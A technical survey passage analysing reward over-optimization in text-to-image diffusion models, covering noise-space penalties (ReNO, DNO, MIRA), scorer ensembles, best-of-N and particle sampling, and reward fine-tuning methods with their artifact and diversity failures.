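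Comparing seeds within one prompt doesn't measure similarity across prompts. If portraits, landscapes and cats all acquire the same golden glow, the cats may still differ from one another as much as before. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) therefore reports LPIPS both within each prompt and across all samples. Even LPIPS across all samples can stay high if the subjects differ enough. Comparing color histograms between prompts, before and after optimization, would test for a shared palette more directly.

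## Attempts to keep optimization inside the model's distribution

Held-out scorers and distance measures can detect over-optimized images after they are generated, while several other methods try to prevent them. The approach that needs the least compute restricts the noise, whose correct distribution has a simple formula, unlike the distribution of normal images, for which no formula is known.

### The length of the noise

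Stable Diffusion 1.5's starting noise consists of $d = 16{,}384$ Gaussian numbers, each with an average square of 1. Its squared length averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d} \approx 181$, so its length is typically about 128, give or take 0.7.

Random draws avoid the origin because there is almost no room near it. The volume of a thin shell at radius $\rho$ grows like $\rho^{d-1}$, so the density of the length is proportional to $\rho^{d-1} e^{-\rho^2/2}$. ReNO's penalty is the logarithm of this expression:

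$$K(z) = (d-1)\log\|z\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 .$$

It peaks at $\|z\| = \sqrt{d-1}$, which is almost exactly 128.

Eyring and colleagues multiply $K$ by 0.01, which makes it a mild constraint. At a length of 138, about 14 standard deviations too long, $K$ is about 98 below its peak, so the penalty is only about 1, which one extra point of ImageReward would offset.

The penalty also ignores direction. Its gradient is

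$$\nabla K(z) = \Big(\frac{d-1}{\|z\|^2} - 1\Big)\, z,$$

which can lengthen or shorten the vector but never turn it. A vector of 16,384 ones has length $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$, so it passes. No one would ever draw it. The average of that many Gaussian numbers has a standard deviation of 1/128, and here the average is 1.

### Testing the noise for patterns

Tang and colleagues designed a stricter test for Direct Noise Optimization (DNO). They cut the noise into $m$ short vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$ of $k$ numbers each, and compute

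$$\delta_1 = \Big\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i\Big\|, \qquad \delta_2 = \Big\|\frac{1}{m}\sum_i z_i z_i^\top - I\Big\|.$$

For real noise both values are close to zero. The first grows when the numbers do not average out, and the second when their spread is wrong or when neighbors within a short vector move together. Standard results on Gaussian vectors limit how often a random draw would produce values this large:

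$$p_1 = \min\Big\{1,\; 2e^{-m\delta_1^2/2k}\Big\}, \qquad p_2 = \min\Big\{1,\; 2e^{-\frac{m}{2}\left(\max\{\sqrt{1+\delta_2}-1-\sqrt{k/m},\,0\}\right)^2}\Big\}.$$

(The paper prints "max" where the outer "min" stands here. That must be a misprint, because the bounds could then never fall below 1.)

With $k = 2$, the vector of ones splits into 8,192 copies of $(1,1)$, so $\delta_1^2 = 2$ and $p_1 = 2e^{-4096}$. The all-zero vector has exactly the expected average but no spread, so $\delta_2 = 1$ and $p_2$ is about $2e^{-651}$.

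DNO adds the logarithms of both bounds to the objective:

$$\max_z \; r(M(z)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[\log p_1(\Pi z) + \log p_2(\Pi z)\big],$$

where $\Pi$ puts the numbers in a random order. Each optimization step averages over 100 such orders. Noise that looks normal pays little or nothing, because the bounds cannot exceed 1. In a trial with the darkness score, $k=2$ and $k=10$ worked better than $k=1$ or $k=100$. Large values of $k$ leave too few short vectors for the bounds to be tight.

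Because of the random reordering, the test reliably detects wrong values but hardly detects wrong arrangements. Sorting a genuine Gaussian draw from smallest to largest produces a smooth ramp that no generator ever receives as noise, but the ramp contains the same numbers as the original draw, so its average penalty over all orders is identical. Tang and colleagues explain the weak result at $k=1$ by noting that a single number has no neighbors to correlate with. The reordering casts doubt on this explanation too, because after a random shuffle, the average correlation between neighbors depends only on the mean and spread, which $k=1$ already checks.

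### Black animals and bright images

Tang and colleagues tested the penalty on prompts that conflict with the score being optimized. They optimized brightness for prompts such as "black rabbit" and darkness for prompts such as "white chicken", and averaged the results over 1,000 random seeds. They used the CLIP score and a multimodal language model's image–text matching score as independent checks.

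The penalty slightly slowed the rise in brightness or darkness, and scores on both checks stayed higher throughout the run than without it. When Tang and colleagues compared pairs of images with almost the same target score, the animals were more likely to keep the requested color with the penalty. The optimizer brightened or darkened the background instead, sometimes making it pure white or pure black. Stable Diffusion rarely produces such backgrounds from a prompt alone, so in these cases the penalty allowed a useful departure from the model's usual output.

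In the unpenalized black-duck run, the bounds fell almost to zero around step 20, when the duck looked blue, and by step 50 the duck was white. That coincidence is weak evidence, since both the noise and the duck drift as steps accumulate. The runs with the penalty are better evidence because they changed only the noise constraint.

The penalty has much less effect with learned scorers. When Tang and colleagues optimized the aesthetic predictor, PickScore or HPSv2, the noise stayed closer to normal even without a penalty, and they reduced $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.1. When they optimized the aesthetic predictor, the penalty kept HPSv2 and PickScore scores from falling and had no significant effect on optimization speed. Tang and colleagues suggest that the aesthetic predictor already gives low scores to images far outside the normal range.

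That may be true of broken images, but not of attractive pictures of the wrong thing. Zhai and colleagues ran DNO with its noise penalty switched on and still got the garish colors described earlier, so typical noise does not guarantee a good image.

### MIRA and the distance between images

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the constraint belongs on the images. Their method, MIRA, minimizes

$$-r(x_0, c) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_0 \mid z, c)\,\|\,p(x_0 \mid z_0, c)\big),$$

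where $z_0$ is the original random draw and $z$ the optimized noise. They motivate it with a proposition: closeness between two noise vectors does not imply closeness between the resulting image distributions.

The proof uses a toy sampler, $x_{t-1} = \theta x_t + \varepsilon_t$, with fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ at each of $T$ steps. For two starting points,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2 .$$

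For any fixed $\theta$ and $\sigma$, this goes to zero as the starting points approach each other. With $\theta = 1.05$, $\sigma = 1$ and $T = 50$, the factor in front is only 0.05. The formula does show that no single factor works for every generator, because $\theta$ can be arbitrarily large. Whether a real generator is that sensitive is an empirical question. The paper's example images, in which tiny changes to the noise produce visibly different pictures, are more relevant to that question than the proof.

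The proposition is trivially true for a deterministic sampler, because each noise vector produces exactly one image. The KL divergence between two distributions that each contain a single, different image is infinite, even if the images differ imperceptibly in one pixel. This is the limit $\sigma \to 0$ in the toy formula. The same applies to MIRA's main experiments, which use a stochastic sampler but optimize the noise injected at every step along with the starting noise, and together these determine the image. Read literally, the penalty is then zero if the image is unchanged and infinite otherwise.

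The proposition is also somewhat misdirected, because neither ReNO's length term nor DNO's pattern test requires the noise to stay near $z_0$. Two independent noise draws lie about 181 units apart, yet they pass both tests and usually produce normal but quite different pictures.

### What MIRA's penalty computes

Since nobody can compute the KL divergence for real images, Zhai and colleagues replace it with

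$$S_0 - S, \qquad S = \sum_t \sigma_t^2\,\|s(x_t \mid z, c)\|^2,$$

where $s$ is the gradient of the log probability along the denoising path and $S_0$ is the same sum for the original noise. They describe this as an upper-bound surrogate for the KL divergence.

A difference of squared lengths does not measure the distance between two vectors. It is zero for $(3,4)$ and $(-3,-4)$, which point in opposite directions, and $25 - 100 = -75$ for $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$. A KL divergence is never negative, so neither is any upper bound on one. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values in their measurements to sampling error, but the formula can produce negative values without it.

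The algorithm computes $S_0$ once, before optimization starts, so it is a constant and drops out of the gradient. Minimizing $-r + \beta(S_0 - S)$ is therefore the same as maximizing $r + \beta S$. Nothing in that objective pulls the picture back toward the original, and raising $S$ still improves the objective after $S$ has passed $S_0$.

The paper's derivation approximates $s$ by $-(x_t - \mu_\theta)/\sigma_t^2$. Substituting this into $S$ gives the total squared length of the injected noise, which is unrelated to what the image shows. If the network estimates $s$ instead, $S$ is roughly the squared length of the noise the network predicts. This may well discourage some bad images, but it doesn't compare one image with another.

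A valid bound would be simpler. If two runs of a stochastic sampler differ only in their starting noise, they follow the same rule from the second step on, so the divergence between the whole paths comes from the first step alone:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \frac{\|\mu_\theta(z, T) - \mu_\theta(z_0, T)\|^2}{2 s_T^2},$$

with $\mu_\theta$ the center of the base model's step and $s_T$ the strength of its noise. This is never negative, and it is zero when $z = z_0$.

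### How well MIRA works

Zhai and colleagues compared methods on 45 animal prompts using Stable Diffusion 1.5. GPT-4o chose between each method's image and the unoptimized one.

| Method | Minutes per image | Aesthetic score (target) | CLIPScore | Preferred to base, aesthetic target | Brightness (target) | Preferred to base, brightness target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.04 | 5.37 | – | – | −0.12 | – |
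| Best-of-50 | 1.6 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 56% | 0.11 | 76% |
| DNO | 5 | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% | 0.95 | 76% |
| MIRA | 5 | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% | 0.81 | 91% |

DNO raised the aesthetic score by 3.7 points, yet GPT-4o preferred the unoptimized image more than half the time. This is one of the clearest cases of reward hacking in the literature, although the judging instructions contributed to GPT-4o's preference. It was told to favor images with soft, natural light and without overly vibrant colors or extreme sharpening, which explicitly penalizes DNO's typical faults.

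People also preferred MIRA's images. In the user study mentioned earlier, MIRA's win rate against DNO was 80.3 percent, with ties counted as half a win. On SDXL, with HPSv2 as the target and more varied prompts, it dropped to 55.75 percent. The generator, the scorer and the prompts all changed between these two studies, so any of them could explain the smaller lead. One possible reason is that HPSv2 receives the prompt, which makes it harder for DNO to drift from the subject. On SDXL-Turbo, MIRA's win rate against ReNO was 63.35 percent.

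MIRA gained only 0.28 points on the aesthetic predictor, a thirteenth of DNO's gain. So little optimization will rarely ruin an image, and it at least partly explains why MIRA's images moved so much less than DNO's in CLIP's feature space. Comparing MIRA with a DNO run stopped at a score of 5.65 would show whether the penalty does anything that optimizing less would not. Zhai and colleagues also measure drift with the surrogate itself, which stays near zero for MIRA and grows for DNO, but MIRA optimizes the surrogate directly.

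They also criticize DNO because its score rises with the number of denoising steps, while MIRA's stays nearly flat. But more steps give DNO more noise to adjust, so its score should rise whether or not the images get worse.

Best-of-50 raised the aesthetic score more than twice as much as MIRA did, in a third of the time, and the gap in GPT-4o's preferences is only two prompts out of 45. MIRA did better on brightness, which it raised four times as much as best-of-50 did while keeping the images recognizable. Its penalty therefore seems to help when the score is crude and the optimizer has to go far.

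Zhai and colleagues extended the method to scores without a gradient, such as the size of a compressed file. MIRA-DPO keeps two noise vectors, generates an image from each, and treats the higher-scoring one as the winner. Its loss then increases $S_0 - S$ for the winner relative to the loser. MIRA penalizes this same quantity as drift, so a drift penalty cannot explain why MIRA-DPO's pig and rabbit stayed recognizable while DNO's turned nearly blank.

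### Several scorers at once

ReNO relies more on its choice of objective than on its length term. An image that exploits one scorer may not exploit another, so Eyring and colleagues optimize for four at once. They tested the scorers separately and in combination on SD-Turbo, using the attribute categories of T2I-CompBench and the aesthetic predictor, which was not used in the optimization.

| Scorers optimized | Color | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic predictor |
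|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| PickScore and HPSv2 | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.677 | 5.776 |
| HPSv2 and ImageReward | 0.771 | 0.623 | 0.752 | 5.692 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

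CLIPScore and ImageReward improved the match with the prompt but lowered the aesthetic score. Adding HPSv2 to ImageReward restored it with no real drawback, and the remaining two scorers added very little. Combining PickScore with HPSv2, which share an architecture, did much worse on attributes than any combination that included ImageReward.

The weights partly explain this. If each scorer's usual range is rescaled to 0 to 1, ImageReward has a weight of 4, HPSv2 and CLIPScore have 1 each, and PickScore has 0.5. ImageReward therefore has more than 60 percent of the total weight, and an image that exploits it can score slightly lower on the others and still get a higher total.

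Eyring and colleagues also left out one scorer at a time and checked whether its score still rose. On SD-Turbo, ImageReward rose from 0.55 to 1.24 when left out, improving for 90 percent of images. The three remaining scorers were all CLIP models, unlike ImageReward, so this is decent evidence of real gains. HPSv2 improved for 95 percent of images when left out, but this is weaker evidence because PickScore, another CLIP model, was among the targets. PixArt-α DMD reached the highest scores of the models in this test but had the lowest GenEval average after ReNO, so high scores did not identify the best generator.

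The previous section's model, in which shared and separate errors each vary as much as quality does, shows how far averaging can go. A gain of 3 points on one scorer brought 1 point of quality. Selecting images 3 points above average on the mean of four such scorers brings

$$3 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + 1 + \tfrac14} \approx 1.33,$$

and an unlimited number of scorers would bring 1.5. The common error never averages out.

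Eyring and colleagues tried optimizing images for the aesthetic predictor's score. The score rose, but the images did not always look better. They attributed this to the predictor not receiving the prompt, and left it out of the ensemble.

### Stopping early

ReNO also stops after 50 steps and clips each gradient to a length of 0.1. With a learning rate of 5, the noise would move at most 0.5 units per step without momentum, but momentum lets steps in a consistent direction grow to as much as 5 units. As the algorithm is written, the noise can travel at most 21 units in the first 10 steps but 205 in all 50, which is more than the 181 units between two unrelated draws. The limits prevent large early jumps, but they don't guarantee that the final noise is close to the original. Eyring and colleagues observe that in practice the optimized picture still shares significant details with the first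 one, probably because the gradient keeps changing direction.

Early stopping needs no model of what normal images look like, and it works against any exploit that takes many steps to find. However, the right time to stop varies. The black duck had already turned blue at step 20, while ReNO's images were still improving at that step. The target score can't be used to choose the stopping point because it keeps rising. ReNO returns the image with the highest target score from the whole run, so it tends to favor late images. A held-out scorer or the noise test could be used to decide when to stop, but it would then no longer be an independent check.

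### Best-of-N

Selection avoids the difficulty of defining normal noise, because every candidate comes from the base model. The KL formula for best-of-N follows from ranks. Let $v$ be the fraction of the base model's images that a given image outscores. For random images $v$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of $N$ its density is $N v^{N-1}$. If no two images tie,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N v^{N-1}\log\big(N v^{N-1}\big)\,dv = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

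Ties in score can only lower the divergence. For $N = 50$, it is at most 2.9 nats (units based on natural logarithms), whatever the scorer. A stronger guarantee is that no kind of image can become more than $N$ times as common as it was, because the selected image is one of $N$ ordinary draws.

The earlier example of a flawed scorer, which loved a glitch found in one image in 1,000, shows what this protects against.

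| $N$ | Share of glitches | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.59 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.70 |
| 200 | 18.1% | −0.09 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −2.79 |

Exact sampling from the reward-tilted distribution never got above 0.27 here, at any $\lambda$. Best-of-N does better because it uses only the order of the scores, so a glitch that outscores a good image by ten points is no more likely to be chosen over it than one that outscores it by one. With the tilt, every extra point multiplies the glitch's probability relative to the good image. Best-of-N still fails once $N$ is large enough that most batches contain a glitch.

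### Particle methods

Best-of-N spends as much computation on weak candidates as on promising ones. Particle methods, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, compare candidates while they are still noisy. Like FMTT, described earlier, they copy promising candidates ("particles") and drop weak ones. To choose between them, they weight each candidate. According to *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025), the weights usually approximate the soft value function, which is essentially $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t]$, the quantity whose gradient exact guidance requires.

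Feynman–Kac (FK) Steering belongs to this family. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes it as evaluating the reward over a population of particles. The target is again a tilted distribution. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) adopts the formulation of Singhal and colleagues, who introduced FK Steering, and reweights entire denoising paths by the exponential of the final score.

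If every step comes from the base model, a particle's weight can simply be

$$e^{\lambda[r(\hat x_0(x_{t-1})) - r(\hat x_0(x_t))]},$$

the exponential of how much its predicted score has just improved. Multiplied along a path, these weights cancel except at the two ends, so what counts in the end is the score of the finished image. A blurry early estimate can still do harm by eliminating a good layout before its score has had time to recover.

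Repeated selection also weakens the guarantee of best-of-N, because each round can make a kind of image up to $N$ times as common. Four rounds among 16 particles, counting the final choice, can make it up to $16^4 = 65{,}536$ times as common, compared with 16 times for best-of-16.

### DAS

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, combine particles with gradient guidance. Their method, Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), is therefore not a replacement for gradients but a way of correcting them. It proposes each step from

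$$m(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta + s_t^2\, \tau_{t-1} \lambda\, \nabla r(\hat x_0(x_t)),\; s_t^2 I\big)$$

and gives the result the weight

$$w = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{m(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} \cdot \frac{e^{\tau_{t-1}\lambda\, r(\hat x_0(x_{t-1}))}}{e^{\tau_t \lambda\, r(\hat x_0(x_t))}} .$$

The first fraction compares how likely the step was under the base model with how likely it was under guidance. The second raises the particle's weight when its score rises. A particle that reached its position only because the gradient pushed it there loses weight, unless its score improved enough to offset the loss.

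Kim and colleagues raise the factor $\tau$ from 0 to 1 during sampling, which they call tempering. This keeps guidance and selection weak while the predicted image is blurry, as in the damped guidance described earlier, but the schedule here is a tuned exponential and is not derived from the remaining uncertainty. Without tempering, one or two particles can take nearly all the weight in the first few steps, so the other particles are wasted.

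Kim and colleagues prove that averages computed from DAS converge to those of the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows, and that tempering never increases their upper bound on the remaining error. Practical runs of DAS use far fewer particles than the thousands that older particle methods typically needed, so they do not reach the limit described in the proof. Two-dimensional tests give some reassurance, since DAS found every cluster that the tilted distribution should contain when the base distribution had several separate clusters. It also came closer to the correct distribution than one-guess guidance did.

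Kim and colleagues optimized the aesthetic predictor and PickScore separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5. DAS scored well on the target, while HPSv2, ImageReward and two measures of variety stayed close to their levels under ordinary guidance. The PickScore comparison by other researchers in the previous section is consistent with this result, since ImageReward rose much more with DAS than with DNO.

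Zhai and colleagues compared MIRA with selection methods, giving it the same running time as each. CoDe, one of the methods compared, selects among candidates block by block during denoising. MIRA used 9 gigabytes of memory.

| MIRA compared with | MIRA preferred, aesthetic | MIRA preferred, darkness | MIRA preferred, brightness | Memory of the other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FK Steering, 16 particles | 58% | 76% | 73% | 20.6 GB |
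| DAS, 8 particles | 38% | 78% | 80% | 23.9 GB |
| CoDe, 20 candidates | 56% | 73% | 78% | 24.5 GB |
| Best-of-50 | 53% | 80% | 82% | 2.6 GB |

On aesthetics, the judge preferred DAS for 28 of the 45 prompts. Random choices would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven, so this is only weak evidence that DAS is better. The other three aesthetic comparisons are even closer. None of these comparisons supports using MIRA's gradients, since best-of-50 does about as well with less memory.

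MIRA's lead on brightness and darkness is too large to be chance. Best-of-50 and FK Steering depend on candidates that the base model already produces, and it rarely produces extremely bright or dark pictures. DAS can use its gradient to move beyond those candidates, but Zhai and colleagues ran it with its default settings, and a $\lambda$ chosen for aesthetic scores may be far too small for a brightness score that varies over a much narrower range.

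## How fine-tuning on the same scorers goes wrong

Reward fine-tuning changes the generator's weights, so an exploit can affect every later image. If a scorer overrates glossy skin in portraits, training adjusts weights that the generator also uses for landscapes, and the gloss can appear in images generated from prompts that were never in the training set.

### Learning from score values

Policy-gradient methods come from reinforcement learning and treat each denoising step as a decision. A stochastic sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian, so each step it takes has a probability, and training can raise or lower that probability. DDPO (2023) follows the gradient

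$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \Big].$$

Policy-gradient fine-tuning generates images, scores them, and makes the steps behind high-scoring images more likely relative to the others. It doesn't differentiate the scorer, so the score can come from a neural network, an object detector, or the image's file size.

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO (both 2025) generate a group of $G$ images for the same prompt and compare them with one another:

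$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

They then maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i,t} \min\big(\ell_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\ell_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}).$$

The ratio $\ell_{i,t}$ compares a step's probability under the updated network with its probability under the network that generated the image. Clipping removes the incentive to change that probability much in a single update. The KL penalty is optional, and $1/\beta$ corresponds to $\lambda$ in the reward-tilted distribution. Flow models usually sample with an ODE, whose steps are deterministic, so these methods use the matching SDE during training.

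Scorer errors can enter the weights in two ways here. First, every step of an image gets the same credit, a signal that *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) calls coarse. If an image scores well because of its colors, training also reinforces the steps that set its layout. Second, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences. Scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would. Once the images in a group are about equally good, the scorer's small errors can change the weights as much as real differences in quality did.

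### Learning from the scorer's gradient

ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp (all 2023) backpropagate the score into the weights. They share the objective

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\, x_T}\big[r(x_0(x_T, c; \theta), c)\big],$$

whose gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} r(x_0, c)\Big].$$

ReFL, AlignProp and DRaFT differ in how much of the sampling run they backpropagate through. ReFL stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image directly from there, and backpropagates through that prediction. AlignProp backpropagates through a randomly chosen number of steps. DRaFT can use the whole run or only the last $K$ steps, and it saves memory by training LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to the frozen network.

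Fine-tuning can change an image's overall layout even when the gradient is limited to late denoising steps. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) trained SDXL on PickScore and differentiated only the last step. For a prompt about an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn, the trained model gave nearly the same pose and background for every seed. The last step itself has little effect on layout, but every step uses the same weights, so an update computed at the end also changes the early steps that set the layout.

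### Artifacts under every reward

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, which generates images as a sequence of discrete tokens rather than by diffusion. They compared four rewards: HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge prompt match (ORM), and HPSv2 combined with Grounding DINO. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps.

Fine-tuning on HPSv2 produced vivid, oversaturated images that matched the prompt less well. With the detector and ORM, the scenes were plain, with the requested objects in the center, and aesthetic scores fell. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier gains, but the colors were still too strong.

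All four runs produced structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether scorers detect such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artifacts for the same prompt.

| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Artifact scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
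| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPSv2's results were indistinguishable from chance. The aesthetic predictor scored the damaged image higher more often than chance would easily explain. The detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score, so training on them does little to discourage a distorted racket as long as it remains recognizable.

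Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as a remedy. Its score is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. A language model repeatedly rewrote the question using examples the scorer had misjudged, which required only about 200 labeled samples. The scorer's 80 percent accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tuned the question on curated images of the same kind as the test images.

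They added ArtifactReward to the training objective and had GPT-4o grade the resulting models on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge.

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B model | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B model | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
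| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in both models but slightly lowered their aesthetic scores, probably because it discouraged exaggerated color. The table only partly supports the claim that HPSv2 training is reward hacking. That training improved the small model on all three measures, including artifacts, but made the large model less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. One explanation is that the small model started out so weak that even training on a crude reward could correct many real faults.

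### Unrequested people and a single look

Over-optimization can also add content that the prompt did not ask for. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a scorer from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained the same generator against it with a faster variant of Flow-GRPO. PickScore, which they held out, at first rose with the target score but later stalled or declined. By step 780, human figures were appearing in scenes whose prompts did not mention people, and images drifted toward animation when the prompt named no style.

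They attribute the human figures to the scorer rating images with people higher. They show examples but don't report how often the figures appear, and they used their own scorer, so fine-tuning on HPSv2 or PickScore might not produce the same figures. Jena and colleagues found a similar drift in style when they trained models on HPSv2 and PickScore, which made cartoonish images even for prompts that asked for a photo.

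Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, use "preference mode collapse" for convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring images, such as glossy, overexposed pictures with nearly the same face. They measure it with 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for variety, in four parts:

- **Faces.** A face-recognition network turns each portrait into a vector, and the measure is the average cosine similarity between portraits. Lower is more varied.
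- **Styles.** Each generated painting is matched to the real painting closest in style. The measure estimates how much of a large art collection such matches would eventually cover, relative to the coverage that real paintings achieve.
- **Layouts.** A detector draws boxes around the objects, and the measure is one minus the average overlap between images made from the same prompt.
- **Tones.** The measure adds the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across images.

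The tone measure can reveal a shared palette that DINO features would miss.

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2, using several methods, including their own, D²-Align. In one row, the training target also includes the CLIP score.

| Method | HPSv2.1 (target) | GenEval | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
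| FLUX alone | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO with CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO had the highest target score but lost three quarters of FLUX's style coverage. Twenty people judged which model best produced the requested variety. For tones, they chose FLUX 26.7 percent of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3 percent and Flow-GRPO 7.7 percent.

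This collapse counts as reward hacking because the prompts called for variety. If a prompt specifies dim lighting and the model produces its usual bright gloss, the image is worse even on its own. The drop in GenEval also supports this reading. However, Chen and colleagues retrained the rival methods themselves and used Flow-GRPO settings designed for PickScore, so a better-tuned run might have degraded less.

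### Whether collapse is inevitable

DRaFT's creators saw reward hacking as a sign of deficiencies in existing rewards. Jena and colleagues argue that it is unavoidable whenever training simply maximizes the expected score. Their proof uses the calculus of variations, but a shorter argument gives the same result. For any distribution $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x, c)] \le \max_x r(x, c),$$

and the two sides are equal only if $p$ gives all its probability to images with the maximum score. If there is one such image, the optimal generator returns it every time.

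Dropout did not help, for the same reason. The DRaFT paper tried switching off random parts of the scorer during training, in some cases more than 95 percent of it. Averaging over those random choices defines another score, and maximizing that score has the same problem.

The result is correct if training can reach any distribution, nothing penalizes departure from the base model, and no images tie for the highest score. It concerns only the loss of diversity, which even a perfect scorer would cause, so it doesn't refute the view that existing scorers are deficient.

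The first premise is false for real networks, which have limited flexibility and train for a limited time. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that models trained with LoRA still lose much of their variety. The proof does not show how quickly that happens.

Their second premise fails when training includes a KL penalty, because the optimum is then the reward-tilted distribution, which gives nonzero probability to every image the base model can generate.

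The third premise fails for many automatic tests. If GenEval's detector gives full marks to every image with two red apples, any mixture of such images is optimal, and the proof gives no reason to expect collapse. Liang and colleagues nevertheless found missing backgrounds and repetitive compositions when they trained on GenEval alone, so collapse also has causes that the proof does not cover. They describe hacking of such automatic tests as typically more severe than hacking of preference scorers. An empty background does not lower the GenEval reward and may make the objects easier to detect, so training can drift toward it even though images with scenery can score just as well.

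### Annealed Importance Guidance

Jena and colleagues' remedy leaves training alone and changes how the fine-tuned model generates images. Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG) mixes the predictions of the base model and the fine-tuned model:

$$f_{\text{AIG}}(x_t, t) = \gamma(t)\, f_{\text{base}}(x_t, t) + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\, f_\theta(x_t, t).$$

The weight $\gamma$ falls from 1 at the start of sampling to 0 at the end, so the base model determines the composition and the fine-tuned model completes the image. Users can adjust the schedule without retraining.

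In one study, 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine images from AIG with sets from plain DRaFT, across four combinations of generator and scorer. On diversity, AIG won 77 to 87 percent of votes and DRaFT won 3 to 7 percent, and the rest were ties. On quality, AIG won 32 to 58 percent and DRaFT won 16 to 24 percent. Most votes on prompt match were ties.

The study shows that AIG repairs much of the damage from unrestrained training, but its participants did not compare AIG with other repairs. Jena and colleagues made that comparison by plotting the target score against several measures of diversity. AIG offered a better trade-off than a KL penalty or LoRA scaling, which multiplies the fine-tuned LoRA weights by a factor below 1. The advantage was smaller for models trained on HPSv2 than for those trained on PickScore.

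The KL penalty was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Jena and colleagues approximate it by

$$\beta \sum_t \big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t, c)\big\|^2,$$

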